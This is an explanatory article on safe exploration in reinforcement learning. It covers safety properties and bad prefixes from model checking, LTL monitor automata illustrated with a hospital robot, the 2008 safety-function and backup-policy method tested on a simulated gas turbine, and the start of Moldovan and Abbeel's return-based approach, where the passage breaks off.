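# Safe exploration as a safety property: failure states, bad prefixes and guarantees for learning agents

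## What a safety property is: labels, traces and bad prefixes

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a learning agent within its safety requirements while it is still learning. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, but on a hospital robot or a power grid, a crash during training does as much damage as one afterwards. Guaranteeing safety during training first requires an exact definition of a violation. One line of research took that definition from model checking, a branch of computer science that systematically checks whether a model of a system meets a stated requirement.

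### Agents, environments and labels

A learning agent does not start out knowing which actions earn reward, so it has to explore by taking some whose results it has never seen. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a tutorial from Imperial College London, uses a small Pac-Man game as its example. The agent earns 100 points when it collects the food and loses one point on every other step. The safety requirement is to avoid the ghost, but the reward has no term for the ghost, so the requirement has to be specified separately.

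The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, an initial state s₀, a non-empty set A(s) of actions for each state s, and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s. Given a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent aims to maximise the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps t.

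A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general it maps the whole history so far to a probability for each available action; a memoryless policy uses only the current state. Policy and environment together determine how likely each beginning of a run is. In one example from Goodall and colleagues, the environment moves to a certain state with probability 0.7, the policy then picks a certain action with probability 0.4, and that action leads back to the same state with probability 0.5, so runs with this beginning have probability 0.14. An agent in reinforcement learning normally doesn't know P at first and has to learn about it by acting, which is what makes exploration dangerous.

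A run through an MDP visits a sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ …, called its trajectory. Requirements usually concern only a few facts about these states, such as whether the robot has hit something. The designer therefore picks a finite set AP of atomic propositions, which are basic facts that hold or fail in each state, and a labelling function L that maps each state to the set of propositions true there. In the Pac-Man game, AP = {ghost, food}, and L(s) contains "ghost" exactly when the ghost and Pac-Man share a position.

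Replacing each state in a trajectory with its label gives a trace, L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) …. In a four-state example from the lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011), with AP = {fail, try}, the trajectory s₀ s₁ s₁ s₂ s₀ has the trace ∅ {try} {try} {fail} ∅. The fourth state, s₃, also has the empty label ∅, like s₀, so a trace alone does not show which of the two the system was in. A requirement on traces can only express distinctions made by the labels, so the labels must include every distinction that matters for safety.

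### From "something will not happen" to bad prefixes

Lamport (1977) introduced safety as a technical term in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. He wanted to prove the correctness of programs in which several processes run at once, because their steps can interleave in too many orders to test exhaustively. He wrote that there are two essentially different types of property to prove. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen".

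In his first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The producer must never add to a full buffer and the consumer must never take from an empty one, which means the number n of messages in the buffer must stay between 0 and b. Lamport proved this by attaching a condition to every point of each process, then checking that the conditions hold at the start and that no single step of either process makes them fail. He did not have to go through the possible runs.

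The two terms stayed informal for some years. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he made safety rigorous in 1984 and that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985. Today's definitions follow Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences. They reasoned that if a run breaks a safety property, some "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can remedy it.

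Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, a textbook, put the definition in terms of traces. Write Σ for the set of all possible labels, that is, all subsets of AP, and Σ^ω for the set of all infinite traces over Σ. A property P is a subset of Σ^ω, the set of traces that the requirement allows. Then:

- A finite trace u is a bad prefix for P if no infinite trace that begins with u belongs to P.
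- P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P begins with a bad prefix.
- A bad prefix is minimal if no shorter beginning of it is already bad.

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) gives a very small example. Let P contain only two infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, 000… and 111…. Any other sequence contains 01 or 10, and a prefix that includes either one is bad because no continuation of it is in P. Every sequence outside P therefore has a bad prefix, so P is a safety property.

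Lamport's own formalisation differs in assuming that repeating a state, known as stuttering, never changes whether a run satisfies a property. Alpern and Schneider dropped that assumption because they thought requirements like "the value of x differs in any two successive states" should count as safety. Their version is more convenient for learning agents because an MDP moves in countable steps, and rules such as "b must hold at the step after a" refer to those steps directly.

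The simplest safety properties are invariants. For an invariant, P contains exactly the traces in which every label satisfies a single condition Φ. "Never share a position with the ghost" and Lamport's buffer rule are both invariants. In *Model Checking*, Katoen (2019) writes the bad prefixes as a pattern of some number of steps at which Φ holds, followed by one step at which it fails, then anything. A program can check an invariant on a finite system with a known model by visiting every reachable state and testing Φ there. Baier and Katoen show that for a fixed Φ, the time this takes grows linearly with the number of reachable states and transitions. Marking certain states as failures and forbidding the agent to enter them also gives an invariant.

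Many safety properties are not invariants. The textbook's example is a cash machine that must pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. This rule is not an invariant because the state "paying out" alone doesn't show whether a correct PIN was entered first. It is still a safety property because every violation is complete at a definite moment, when the machine pays out before a correct PIN has been entered. Another example from Baier and Katoen is a traffic light on which every red phase must come directly after a yellow one.

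A computer can watch for such violations if the bad prefixes are simple enough. A safety property is regular if some finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one label at a time, accepts exactly its bad prefixes. Every invariant is regular, but Kfoury, in *regular safety properties*, notes that some safety properties are not. An example from the textbook is the requirement that a vending machine never dispense more drinks than the number of coins inserted. This is a safety property because the first unpaid drink completes a bad prefix. It is not regular because a monitor would have to track a surplus of coins that can grow without limit, which no machine with finitely many states can do.

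In *Recognizing safety and liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1987) used Büchi automata to distinguish safety from liveness. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if the machine passes through accepting states infinitely often. It rejects a sequence if it reads a symbol for which it has no transition, or if it runs forever but eventually stops returning to accepting states. The missing transition corresponds to the "bad thing" that a safety property rules out. If every state of the machine can reach an accepting state, making all its states accepting leaves a missing transition as the only cause of rejection. Alpern and Schneider proved that the original machine specifies a safety property exactly when this change does not affect which sequences are accepted.

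### When it is enough to avoid bad prefixes

Whether a system satisfies a safety property depends only on its finite traces. Baier and Katoen prove that a system satisfies a safety property P if and only if none of its finite traces is a bad prefix for P.

Suppose first that the system can produce a bad prefix u. The system never gets stuck, so the run continues, and every infinite continuation of u lies outside P. The system therefore fails P. This argument uses only the definition of a bad prefix, so it holds for any property. Conversely, suppose the system fails P, so that one of its infinite traces lies outside P. If P is a safety property, that trace begins with a bad prefix, which the system has then produced. This step relies on the definition of a safety property and does not hold for other properties.

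Alpern and Schneider define a property P as a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation in P. A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes. For example, "the agent eventually collects the food" is a liveness property because an agent that has gone a million steps without food may still collect it at the next step.

Most real requirements combine safety and liveness. Their 1985 theorem states that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the safety property, take the closure of P, which is the set of all infinite traces whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some trace in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. For the liveness property, take Q, which consists of P together with every trace outside the closure. Any trace in both Q and the closure must be in P, so their intersection is P itself.

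We still need to show that Q is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider did this with topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense ones, but we can also show it directly. Let u be any finite trace. If some trace in P begins with u, that trace is a continuation of u in Q. If no trace in P begins with u, then no trace in the closure does either, so every continuation of u is outside the closure and therefore in Q. In both cases, u has a continuation in Q.

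The theorem shows how much of a mixed requirement a system satisfies by avoiding bad prefixes. P and its closure have the same bad prefixes, because any finite trace that begins a member of one also begins a member of the other. A system that never produces a bad prefix for P therefore satisfies the closure, which is the safety half of P, but it may not satisfy Q. Avoiding bad prefixes is necessary for satisfying any requirement but sufficient only if the requirement is a safety property.

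The safety half, the closure of P, is the informative one because it captures everything about P that can be learned from a finite run. Alpern and Schneider also proved that whenever there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, so we can write any requirement as a pair of demands that no finite run can violate.

In the Pac-Man game, the full task is to avoid the ghost at every step and eventually collect the food. An agent that stays forever in a corner the ghost never visits produces no bad prefix, but it fails the task because it never collects the food. Baier and Katoen note that, in general, an algorithm can easily fulfil a safety property by doing nothing.

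In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. If they cannot climb out but do not drown either, the robot's duty to pull them out eventually is a liveness property, and no finite run violates it, however long they wait. Dargasz concludes that safety constraints alone cannot enforce such a duty. If the robot must instead complete the rescue within ten steps, the duty becomes a safety property, because a tenth step without a rescue completes a bad prefix. Designers who want to check an "eventually" requirement during training therefore usually have to set a specific deadline.

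This limits what one can conclude from a training run. If a monitor has read the labels of the first n steps and found no bad prefix, the run has not violated the safety requirement so far, but step n + 1 may still complete a bad prefix. Baier and Katoen's result is about every finite trace the system can produce, and a training log contains only a few of them, so other runs of the same policy may still violate the requirement. A learning agent also keeps changing its policy, so the system has to include the learner and all its updates, and a clean log under an earlier policy is weak evidence about the current one. A single finite run with a bad prefix, however, is enough to prove that the system has broken the requirement.

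### A robot, a waste bin and a ward

Suppose a hospital robot that has touched waste must not enter a ward until it has been disinfected. Three atomic propositions are enough to express this rule. "Waste" holds in states where the robot is touching waste, "disinfect" where it is being disinfected, and "ward" where it is inside the ward. None of them holds in an empty corridor, so that state has the label ∅.

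Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a compact language for such rules. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977. An LTL formula holds or fails at each step of an infinite trace, and the property it describes is the set of traces on which it holds at the first step. LTL has the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. Xφ means that φ holds at the next step, Gφ that φ holds now and at every later step, and Fφ that φ holds now or at some later step. The formula φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that.

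Ordinary "until" is slightly too strong for the ward. It would oblige the robot to undergo disinfection sooner or later, and the rule contains no such duty: a robot that touches waste and then never goes near a ward has done nothing wrong. Alpern and Schneider used "until" as their first example of a mixed property. It splits into the demand that φ does not fail before ψ happens, which is safety, and the demand that ψ happens eventually, which is liveness. The ward rule needs only the safety half. Logicians call that half "weak until" and write it φ W ψ: φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never comes. The rule is then

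G(waste → (¬ward W disinfect)).

In words, whenever the robot touches waste, it stays out of the ward from that step until it is disinfected, or forever if it never is.

Some LTL formulas can be identified as safety properties by their syntax alone. Goodall and colleagues define a safety fragment whose formulas use only atomic propositions and their negations, "and", "or", X and G. They exclude negation of larger formulas and "until" because either would allow liveness properties, since ¬G¬φ and "true until φ" are both equivalent to Fφ. They also leave out weak until, although adding it would still produce only safety properties. "True weak-until φ" holds on every trace, so it cannot be used to write F, and a violation of ¬ward W disinfect always occurs at a definite step, when the robot is in the ward and disinfection has not yet taken place. Wider versions of the safety fragment include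 weak until.

According to the tutorial, every formula in the fragment has a deterministic finite automaton, called the monitor automaton, that recognises its bad prefixes. The monitor for the ward rule has three states. It starts in "clean" and reads the label of each state the robot visits, including the initial one.

| Monitor state | Label just read | Next monitor state |
|---|---|---|
| clean | no "waste", or "disinfect" present | clean |
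| clean | "waste", with neither "disinfect" nor "ward" | contaminated |
| clean | "waste" and "ward", without "disinfect" | violation |
| contaminated | "disinfect" present | clean |
| contaminated | neither "disinfect" nor "ward" | contaminated |
| contaminated | "ward", without "disinfect" | violation |
| violation | any label | violation |

The monitor accepts exactly the bad prefixes, and its only accepting state is "violation". It never leaves that state, because nothing the robot does later undoes the entry. A trace that ends in "clean" or "contaminated" is not a bad prefix, because it always has at least one allowed continuation, in which the robot is in an empty corridor and the label is ∅ forever. Deleting the violation state and its incoming transitions, and making the other two states accepting, gives a Büchi automaton of the kind that Alpern and Schneider described, with a missing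 transition where the bad thing would happen.

Here are two runs that agree for three steps and then part.

| Step | First run: label | First run: monitor | Second run: label | Second run: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | clean | ∅ | clean |
| 1 | {waste} | contaminated | {waste} | contaminated |
| 2 | ∅ | contaminated | ∅ | contaminated |
| 3 | {disinfect} | clean | {ward} | violation |
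| 4 | {ward} | clean | {disinfect} | violation |

If the first run continues with ∅ forever, its trace ∅ {waste} ∅ {disinfect} {ward} ∅ ∅ … satisfies the formula. In the second run, ∅ {waste} ∅ {ward} is a minimal bad prefix. The disinfection at step 4 comes too late, so the five-step trace is still a bad prefix, but not a minimal one.

Writing the monitor out in full also reveals a case that the English sentence leaves open. If the disinfection station is just inside the ward, some state has the label {ward, disinfect}, and a contaminated robot can enter the ward to use the station without violating the formula. If this is unacceptable, replacing "disinfect" in the formula with "disinfect ∧ ¬ward" rules it out.

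Both runs visit the ward, possibly in the same MDP state, with the same position, battery level and label. The visit is harmless in the first run but a failure in the second, so marking single states as safe or unsafe cannot capture the rule. To prove this, suppose some invariant with condition Φ allowed every trace that the rule allows. The labels ∅, {waste} and {ward} all occur in allowed traces, so each of them satisfies Φ. Φ therefore holds at every step of ∅ {waste} ∅ {ward} ∅ ∅ …, and the invariant allows this trace even though the rule forbids it.

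The ward state lacks one piece of memory. Lamport points out that adding suitable extra variables to a program turns any safety property into an invariant, and in the ward example the extra variable is the monitor's state. When each state of the environment is paired with the current state of the monitor, a construction that shielding methods rely on, the rule becomes "never be in a pair whose second part is 'violation'", which is an invariant again. The pairing also helps the learner, because a memoryless policy that sees only the robot's location has to treat a contaminated robot at the ward door like a clean one. If the policy also sees the monitor's state, it can let the clean robot in and turn the contaminated one away.

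### Bad prefixes and dead ends

The condition that no continuation can repair a prefix is different from the condition that the agent can no longer avoid failure, and much of the difficulty of safe exploration comes from this difference.

The definition of a bad prefix ranges over all of Σ^ω, the set of all infinite sequences of labels, including those the environment cannot generate. Suppose that beyond the waste bin the hospital has a moving walkway that runs straight into the ward, with no disinfection station along it and no way for the robot to stop or turn round. The robot touches waste and rolls onto the walkway. Its trace so far, ∅ {waste} ∅, is not a bad prefix, because the sequence ∅ {waste} ∅ {disinfect} ∅ ∅ … begins the same way and satisfies the rule. The monitor is in "contaminated", as it would be if the robot stood in an ordinary corridor next to a disinfection station. But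 on the walkway, no policy can produce that sequence. The robot is in an irrecoverable state, meaning that it has not yet failed but no choice of actions can guarantee that it will not.

The two conditions also require different knowledge. Whether a finite trace is a bad prefix depends only on the requirement, so an engineer can build the monitor from the formula without having seen the building, and the same monitor works in every hospital that uses the same labels. Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on the transition function P, which the agent doesn't know when it starts to explore. In the walkway example, a monitor that reports only bad prefixes raises its first alarm at the ward door. The last chance to keep the robot out was just before it rolled onto the walkway, when the labels showed only a contamination that is ordinary elsewhere in the building.

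## Failure states defined by a safety function, 2008

A contaminated robot on the walkway has not failed yet, but nothing it can do will reliably prevent failure. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defined such states exactly for learning agents and proposed a way to explore without entering them. All four authors worked at Siemens in Munich and had industrial plants in mind. Reinforcement learning had done well on simulated plants, but an agent exploring a real plant could break it.

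They found little help in earlier work on risk. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, the existing risk-sensitive methods reduced to ordinary reinforcement learning, even though a deterministic machine can be damaged as easily as a random one. Those methods also either assumed known dynamics or allowed bad states during exploration.

### From one threshold to three kinds of state

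A transition from s to s′ is fatal if its reward is below the safety threshold τ. All the other terms follow from τ and the transition function. In the table, "may" means that a result has a probability above zero.

| | State s | Action a in state s |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | (not used for states) | may cause a fatal transition |
| Supercritical | no policy can guarantee, from s onwards, that a fatal transition never occurs | may lead to a supercritical state |
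| Critical | not supercritical, but at least one action is fatal or supercritical | neither fatal nor supercritical, but may lead to a critical state |
| Safe | neither critical nor supercritical | neither fatal, supercritical nor critical |

The paper calls irrecoverable states "supercritical". In the hospital, the spot just before the walkway is critical, because one action there is ruinous but another still keeps the robot out of the ward. Critical and safe states together make up the safe set, the states from which the agent can keep avoiding failure.

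Hans and colleagues call a policy safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and gets from every critical state to a safe state in a finite number of non-fatal transitions. They require that such a policy exists and that exploration begins in a safe state. Random exploration is not safe in this sense, because it may eventually try a fatal action.

The 2008 definition requires a way back to a safe state, which is stricter than requiring the agent to avoid failure. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) uses a toy spaceship that hovers under gravity, with five states and a crash in state 5. In state 4, which the paper calls "unviable", the ship has not crashed but can no longer avoid it. In state 3, exactly one action avoids an eventual crash, and the ship can never get back to states 1 and 2. The ship can survive in state 3 forever, so the state belongs to the safe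 set. Under the 2008 definition, however, state 3 is critical and has no route to a safe state, so this environment has no safe policy. An engineer could accept state 3 if the only goal were to prevent crashes, but not if the agent also had to keep exploring.

If the full model is known, an algorithm can find the irrecoverable states in time linear in the size of the model, but an agent that is still exploring doesn't have that model. Schmalz and Jain (2026) study this problem for testing learned policies. They call a state "safe" if some safe policy exists from it, and a "fault" is a state and action that take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. They show that TarjanSafe, the most effective earlier algorithm on its benchmarks, takes exponential time in the worst case, although it usually outperforms the linear-time algorithm in practice.

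### A turbine past the point of no return

The 2008 paper's test problem, BurnSim, is a simplified gas turbine. The operator wants as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. A state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h, which is zero or more. The agent can decrease the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or increase it by 0.05, and a change that would take the fuel below 0, or up to 1 or beyond, has no effect. With f′ and h′ for the values after the step, the equations are

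h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

and the threshold is τ = −1. The first term of the reward pays for power and the second penalises humming above its minimum of f′/5. Each step multiplies the humming by 2f′ unless it is already at the minimum, so it grows while the fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks below that.

Suppose the turbine is at fuel 0.9 and humming 1.0. The transition to this state earned a reward of about 3.2, far above the threshold. The table shows what happens if the agent then cuts the fuel at every step, and what happens if it does the same starting from humming 0.7.

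| Step | Fuel | Humming (from 1.0) | Reward | Humming (from 0.7) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.21 | 0.70 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 2.80 | 1.19 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.08 | 1.63 | 2.86 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 5.71 | 0.72 | 4.00 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 7.43 | −0.44 | 5.20 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 8.91 | −1.65 (fatal) | 6.24 | −0.06 |
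| 7 | 0.55 | | | 6.86 | −0.61 |
| 8 | 0.50 | | | 6.86 | −0.83 |
| 9 | 0.45 | | | 6.18 | −0.67 |

From humming 1.0 the sixth step is fatal even though the agent did the most cautious thing available throughout. No other policy does better. As long as h is at least 0.1, h′ equals 2f′h, and the reward simplifies to

r = f′²(4 − ((2h − 0.2)/5)²).

The fuel cannot fall by more than 0.05 a step, so under any policy it is at least as high at each step as in the table. The humming is also at least as high, because each step multiplies it by at least twice the new fuel level. After five steps the humming is at least 7.43, which makes the bracket −4.59 or lower. The sixth step multiplies the bracket by f′², which is at least 0.36, so the sixth reward is at most −1.65. A policy that holds or raises the fuel may cause a fatal transition sooner, but no policy can avoid one, so the state (0.9, 1.0) is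 irrecoverable.

When the humming starts at 0.7, the turbine survives, with a lowest reward of −0.83. This state is critical because keeping the fuel at 0.9 for a single step would raise the humming to 1.26, and at that fuel level any humming above about 0.73 is irrecoverable. The rewards of the two starting states differ by less than 0.02 at step 0, so an agent that judged states by their current reward could not usefully tell them apart.

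### An invariant, and what makes it enforceable

In model checking, the requirement that no fatal transition ever occurs is an invariant. Labels belong to states, but Hans and colleagues define failure on transitions, so the state needs an extra bit recording whether the last transition was fatal. The labelling function gives a state the label {fatal} when the bit is set and ∅ otherwise, and the requirement becomes G ¬fatal. BurnSim doesn't need this bit, because its reward depends only on the new fuel and humming.

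A threshold on single rewards can express only invariants. It could cover the ward rule only if the MDP's state included the monitor's state.

The agent can't use the invariant alone as an instruction, because the invariant's monitor, like the one for the ward rule, raises the alarm too late. Starting from humming 1.0, it does so only at step 6. The agent needs a stricter rule that it can always obey. By the definition of irrecoverable states, that rule is to take no action that is fatal or may lead to an irrecoverable state.

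An agent that starts outside the irrecoverable states can always obey this rule, and if it does, it never causes a fatal transition. From any state s that is not irrecoverable, some policy guarantees by definition that no fatal transition occurs. The first action of that policy cannot be fatal, and it cannot lead to an irrecoverable state, because the rest of the policy still provides the guarantee from every state the action may reach. So s has at least one permitted action. Every permitted action leads to a state that is not irrecoverable, where the same argument applies. The rule is also no stricter than necessary, since breaking it risks either an immediate fatal transition or a state where no policy can rule one out.

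### Who decides which states are unsafe

In the 2008 paper, people choose the reward function and τ, but nobody labels states. Once τ is fixed, the dynamics determine which states are irrecoverable. Later surveys often describe the work as if a person had to sort the states. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five types of definition of safety and credits the 2008 paper with the third, in which humans label states as "safe" or "unsafe" and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. If safety rested on human labels, the guarantee would depend on somebody getting them right, and a person looking at a control panel would have trouble guessing that fuel 0.9 with humming 0.7 can be saved and fuel 0.9 with humming 1.0 cannot.

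*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) makes a different simplification. It reports that an action is unsafe if it leads to a fatal transition, which leaves out the irrecoverable states. Under that reading, cutting the fuel from (0.9, 1.0) would count as safe because the next reward is 2.80, and so would the four cuts after it.

The surveys also disagree on what safety means in general. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, sort the definitions in the literature into four aspects: consistent performance, keeping to constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. The 2008 definition falls under constraints, specifically what they call instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step. Cumulative constraints limit a total or an average, so many good steps can offset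 a terrible one.

A drawback of using the reward as the safety function is that better performance can offset danger. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) describes problems in which one or more safety functions must stay above given thresholds, and notes that a common special case uses the objective itself as the safety function. BurnSim is such a case. At fuel 0.4 a transition becomes fatal once the humming exceeds about 6.5, but at fuel 0.9 only once it exceeds about 10.5, because the reward for extra power offsets the penalty for humming. A real combustion chamber is unlikely to tolerate more vibration because it is producing more electricity. Using separate functions for reward and safety avoids this problem. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), for example, one function measures how desirable a state is, and another, with its own known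 threshold, measures how dangerous it is.

### Learning the safety function and the backup policy

The agent doesn't know the turbine's equations, so it cannot compute which actions are supercritical. Hans and colleagues instead use a safety function and a backup policy, and write that with these "safe exploration is basically solved".

The safety function estimates R^π_min(s, a), the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took action a in state s and then followed the backup policy π. Whenever the agent tries an action and then hands over to the backup policy, the lowest reward it receives becomes a training sample, and a regression over these samples predicts the value for untried actions. The agent rejects an action if the prediction falls below τ. The lowest reward distinguishes the two turbine states that the current reward could not. If the agent cuts the fuel at once and the backup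 policy keeps cutting it, the lowest reward is −0.83 starting from humming 0.7 and about −2.8 starting from humming 1.0.

The agent takes an action only if following the backup policy afterwards would keep every reward at or above τ. If the estimates are exact, it can therefore always switch to the backup policy and stay out of danger. However, a weak backup policy makes the estimates pessimistic. Some actions that a better policy could recover from will look unsafe, so the agent explores less than it could.

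The backup policy takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state and cannot tell which actions are safe. It leads the agent back to known states, preferably towards a point where the system can stay at rest. Many plants already have a simple controller, which can serve as the backup policy if it is safe. Where there is no such controller, the agent has to learn a backup policy from recorded data. An ordinary optimal policy may be unsuitable because it maximises the sum of rewards. Rewards of 3, 3 and −1.5 have a higher sum than 1, 1 and 1, even though the first sequence contains a fatal transition. Krasowski (2024), in a dissertation on autonomous vehicles, makes the related criticism that existing methods typically treat safety as a soft requirement, through the reward or constrained optimisation, and so achieve it only in expectation.

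The Bellman optimality equation, from which many learning methods derive an optimal policy, defines the value of an action as the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Hans and colleagues replaced the expectation and the sum with minima:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ ranges over the possible next states and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition. The inner minimum is the worse of the immediate reward and the best that the agent can still guarantee from s′, and the outer minimum is the lowest such value over all possible next states. The backup policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state. In a finite MDP, a state is irrecoverable exactly when its best action has a value below τ.

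The 2008 paper calls the solution that dynamic programming finds "non-trivial" because the equation also has useless solutions. For example, if every reward is above −1000, setting Q to −1000 everywhere solves the equation, since both sides equal −1000. The ordinary equation has only one solution, because discounting shrinks the difference between any two candidates at each update. Without discounting, the result depends on the starting values. In a finite MDP, updates that start from a value above every reward come down to the highest solution, which is the correct one. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a related function with yes-or-no values, and its update doesn't shrink these differences either.

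The level-by-level scheme decides where to explore next. The starting state has level 0. A new state found by trying an action gets a level one higher than the state the agent acted from, and a new state found while the backup policy is running gets the current level. The agent tries every action that the safety function accepts in every state of one level before moving to the next level. The known region therefore grows in small steps, and the regression never has to predict far beyond its data.

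To return to a state with untried actions, the agent searches a graph of the transitions it has seen. This works in small deterministic environments, where a transition that was harmless once will be harmless again. For larger environments, the method groups similar states into clusters and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a route, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target and 0 otherwise. This reward has no term for safety, and the same action may have different effects in two states of the same cluster.

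### Two runs on the simulator

Both experiments used BurnSim, with a safety function fitted locally as a quadratic in fuel and humming. In the first, the backup policy was a fixed controller that increased the fuel when it was at or below 0.4 and decreased it otherwise. The agent planned its paths on the graph, with humming rounded to the nearest 0.02 to keep the number of states small. In the second, the agent used the altered equation to learn its backup policy from a teacher's run of 324 transitions. It kept this policy fixed while exploring, and planned with clusters.

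Neither agent caused a fatal transition, and both explored large parts of the safely explorable region, though the second covered less of it. The paper attributes this to the short teacher run, which left the learned backup policy less safe than it could have been, so the safety function began rejecting actions earlier than necessary.

They then used the collected data to compute policies with two standard methods, dynamic programming and Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which trains a neural network on recorded transitions. The table gives each policy's average reward. They derived the best possible average, 1.166, analytically.

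| Source of the data | Dynamic programming | Neural Fitted Q-Iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.164 | 1.166 |
| Second experiment | 1.132 | 1.166 |

The equations imply that the fixed controller ends up alternating between fuel 0.40 and 0.45, with the humming at its minimum, and earns 0.725 a step on average. Holding the fuel at 0.5 with minimal humming earns exactly 1. Since no step can earn more than 4f′², any policy that averages above 1 has to spend time above fuel 0.5, where the humming grows. The best policy therefore enters the part of the state space where mistakes compound, and the agent could learn it only because it had explored there. The narrower exploration of the second run did almost no harm, but if the best policy had passed through states that the weaker backup policy could not handle, the agent would never have collected the data to find it.

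### Errors, dimensions and chance

These are two runs on a deterministic simulator with two variables, and the paper lists the error of the learned safety function among the open problems. The exploration guarantee holds for exact values of R^π_min, but the agent only estimates them by regression, and the paper gives no bound on the error. The problem is worst at the start, when the only data come from actions of the controller or teacher. For the turbine, nearby samples help predict danger because the lowest future reward changes smoothly with fuel and humming. They would not help a wheeled robot near a stairwell, because the floor a few centimetres from the edge is as good as any other.

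García and Fernández argue that no agent can completely avoid bad states in a high-risk environment without outside knowledge, because an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can mark that state as bad. The 2008 method gets this knowledge from the threshold, the safe starting state, the backup policy and the assumption that the regression extrapolates well. Heim and colleagues do without most of it and learn their safety measure from both failures and successes. Their method reduces failures during learning but can guarantee safety only once the measure has converged.

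The second open problem is high-dimensional state spaces. With 20 fuel levels and humming measured in steps of 0.02, BurnSim has about 8,000 combinations with humming below 8, and the scheme tries every acceptable action in each state it can reach. Adding a variable with 20 levels would raise the number of combinations to 160,000. García and Fernández consider such exhaustive exploration intractable in large state and action spaces, and also note how much data the agent has to store. Later work kept the backup policy without the exhaustive search. For example, the method in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines several backup policies and checks whether at least one can bring the system to safety within a fixed time.

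The third is randomness, and the paper singles out the clustered variant as needing analysis. Its definitions cover random environments, but so strictly that an action with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal transition counts as fatal, just like one that always causes it. If every action in an environment carries some tiny risk, every state is irrecoverable and no safe policy exists. The learned safety function errs in the opposite direction, because it is based only on observed outcomes. If an action is fatal one time in a hundred, there is a 61 per cent chance that 50 trials will all go well, and the lowest recorded reward will then look acceptable. The method also has no measure of the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. Averaging over the possibilities would not be enough, since *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an example of a policy that is safe under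 the average of two possible environments but unsafe given the agent's actual uncertainty between them.

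## Exploring when dynamics or hazards are uncertain, 2012 to 2026

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley objected that earlier methods, including the 2008 one, assess safety using a best estimate of the dynamics without accounting for how uncertain that estimate is.

Suppose a robot leaves its charging room through a door that shuts behind it, and assigns a probability of one half to the door opening from outside. If the two possible environments are averaged into one, each push opens the door with probability one half, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get back in eventually. But the real door either opens on the first push or never opens, so the robot's chance of getting back in is one half.

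Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition functions, and update it after every observation.

### Safety as being able to return

Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed that the MDP was ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. The agent can recover from any mistake in such an environment, so it can explore by favouring the states it has visited least. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which may not recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel instead required the agent to use only policies that preserve its ability to return to where it started.

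The agent follows an exploration policy π_o from a home state s₀ until a random recall time T, and then switches to a return policy π_r. With a risk bound ε, π_o is safe if there is a π_r for which

E_β[ Pr(π_o until time T, then π_r, brings the agent back to s₀) ] ≥ 1 − ε,

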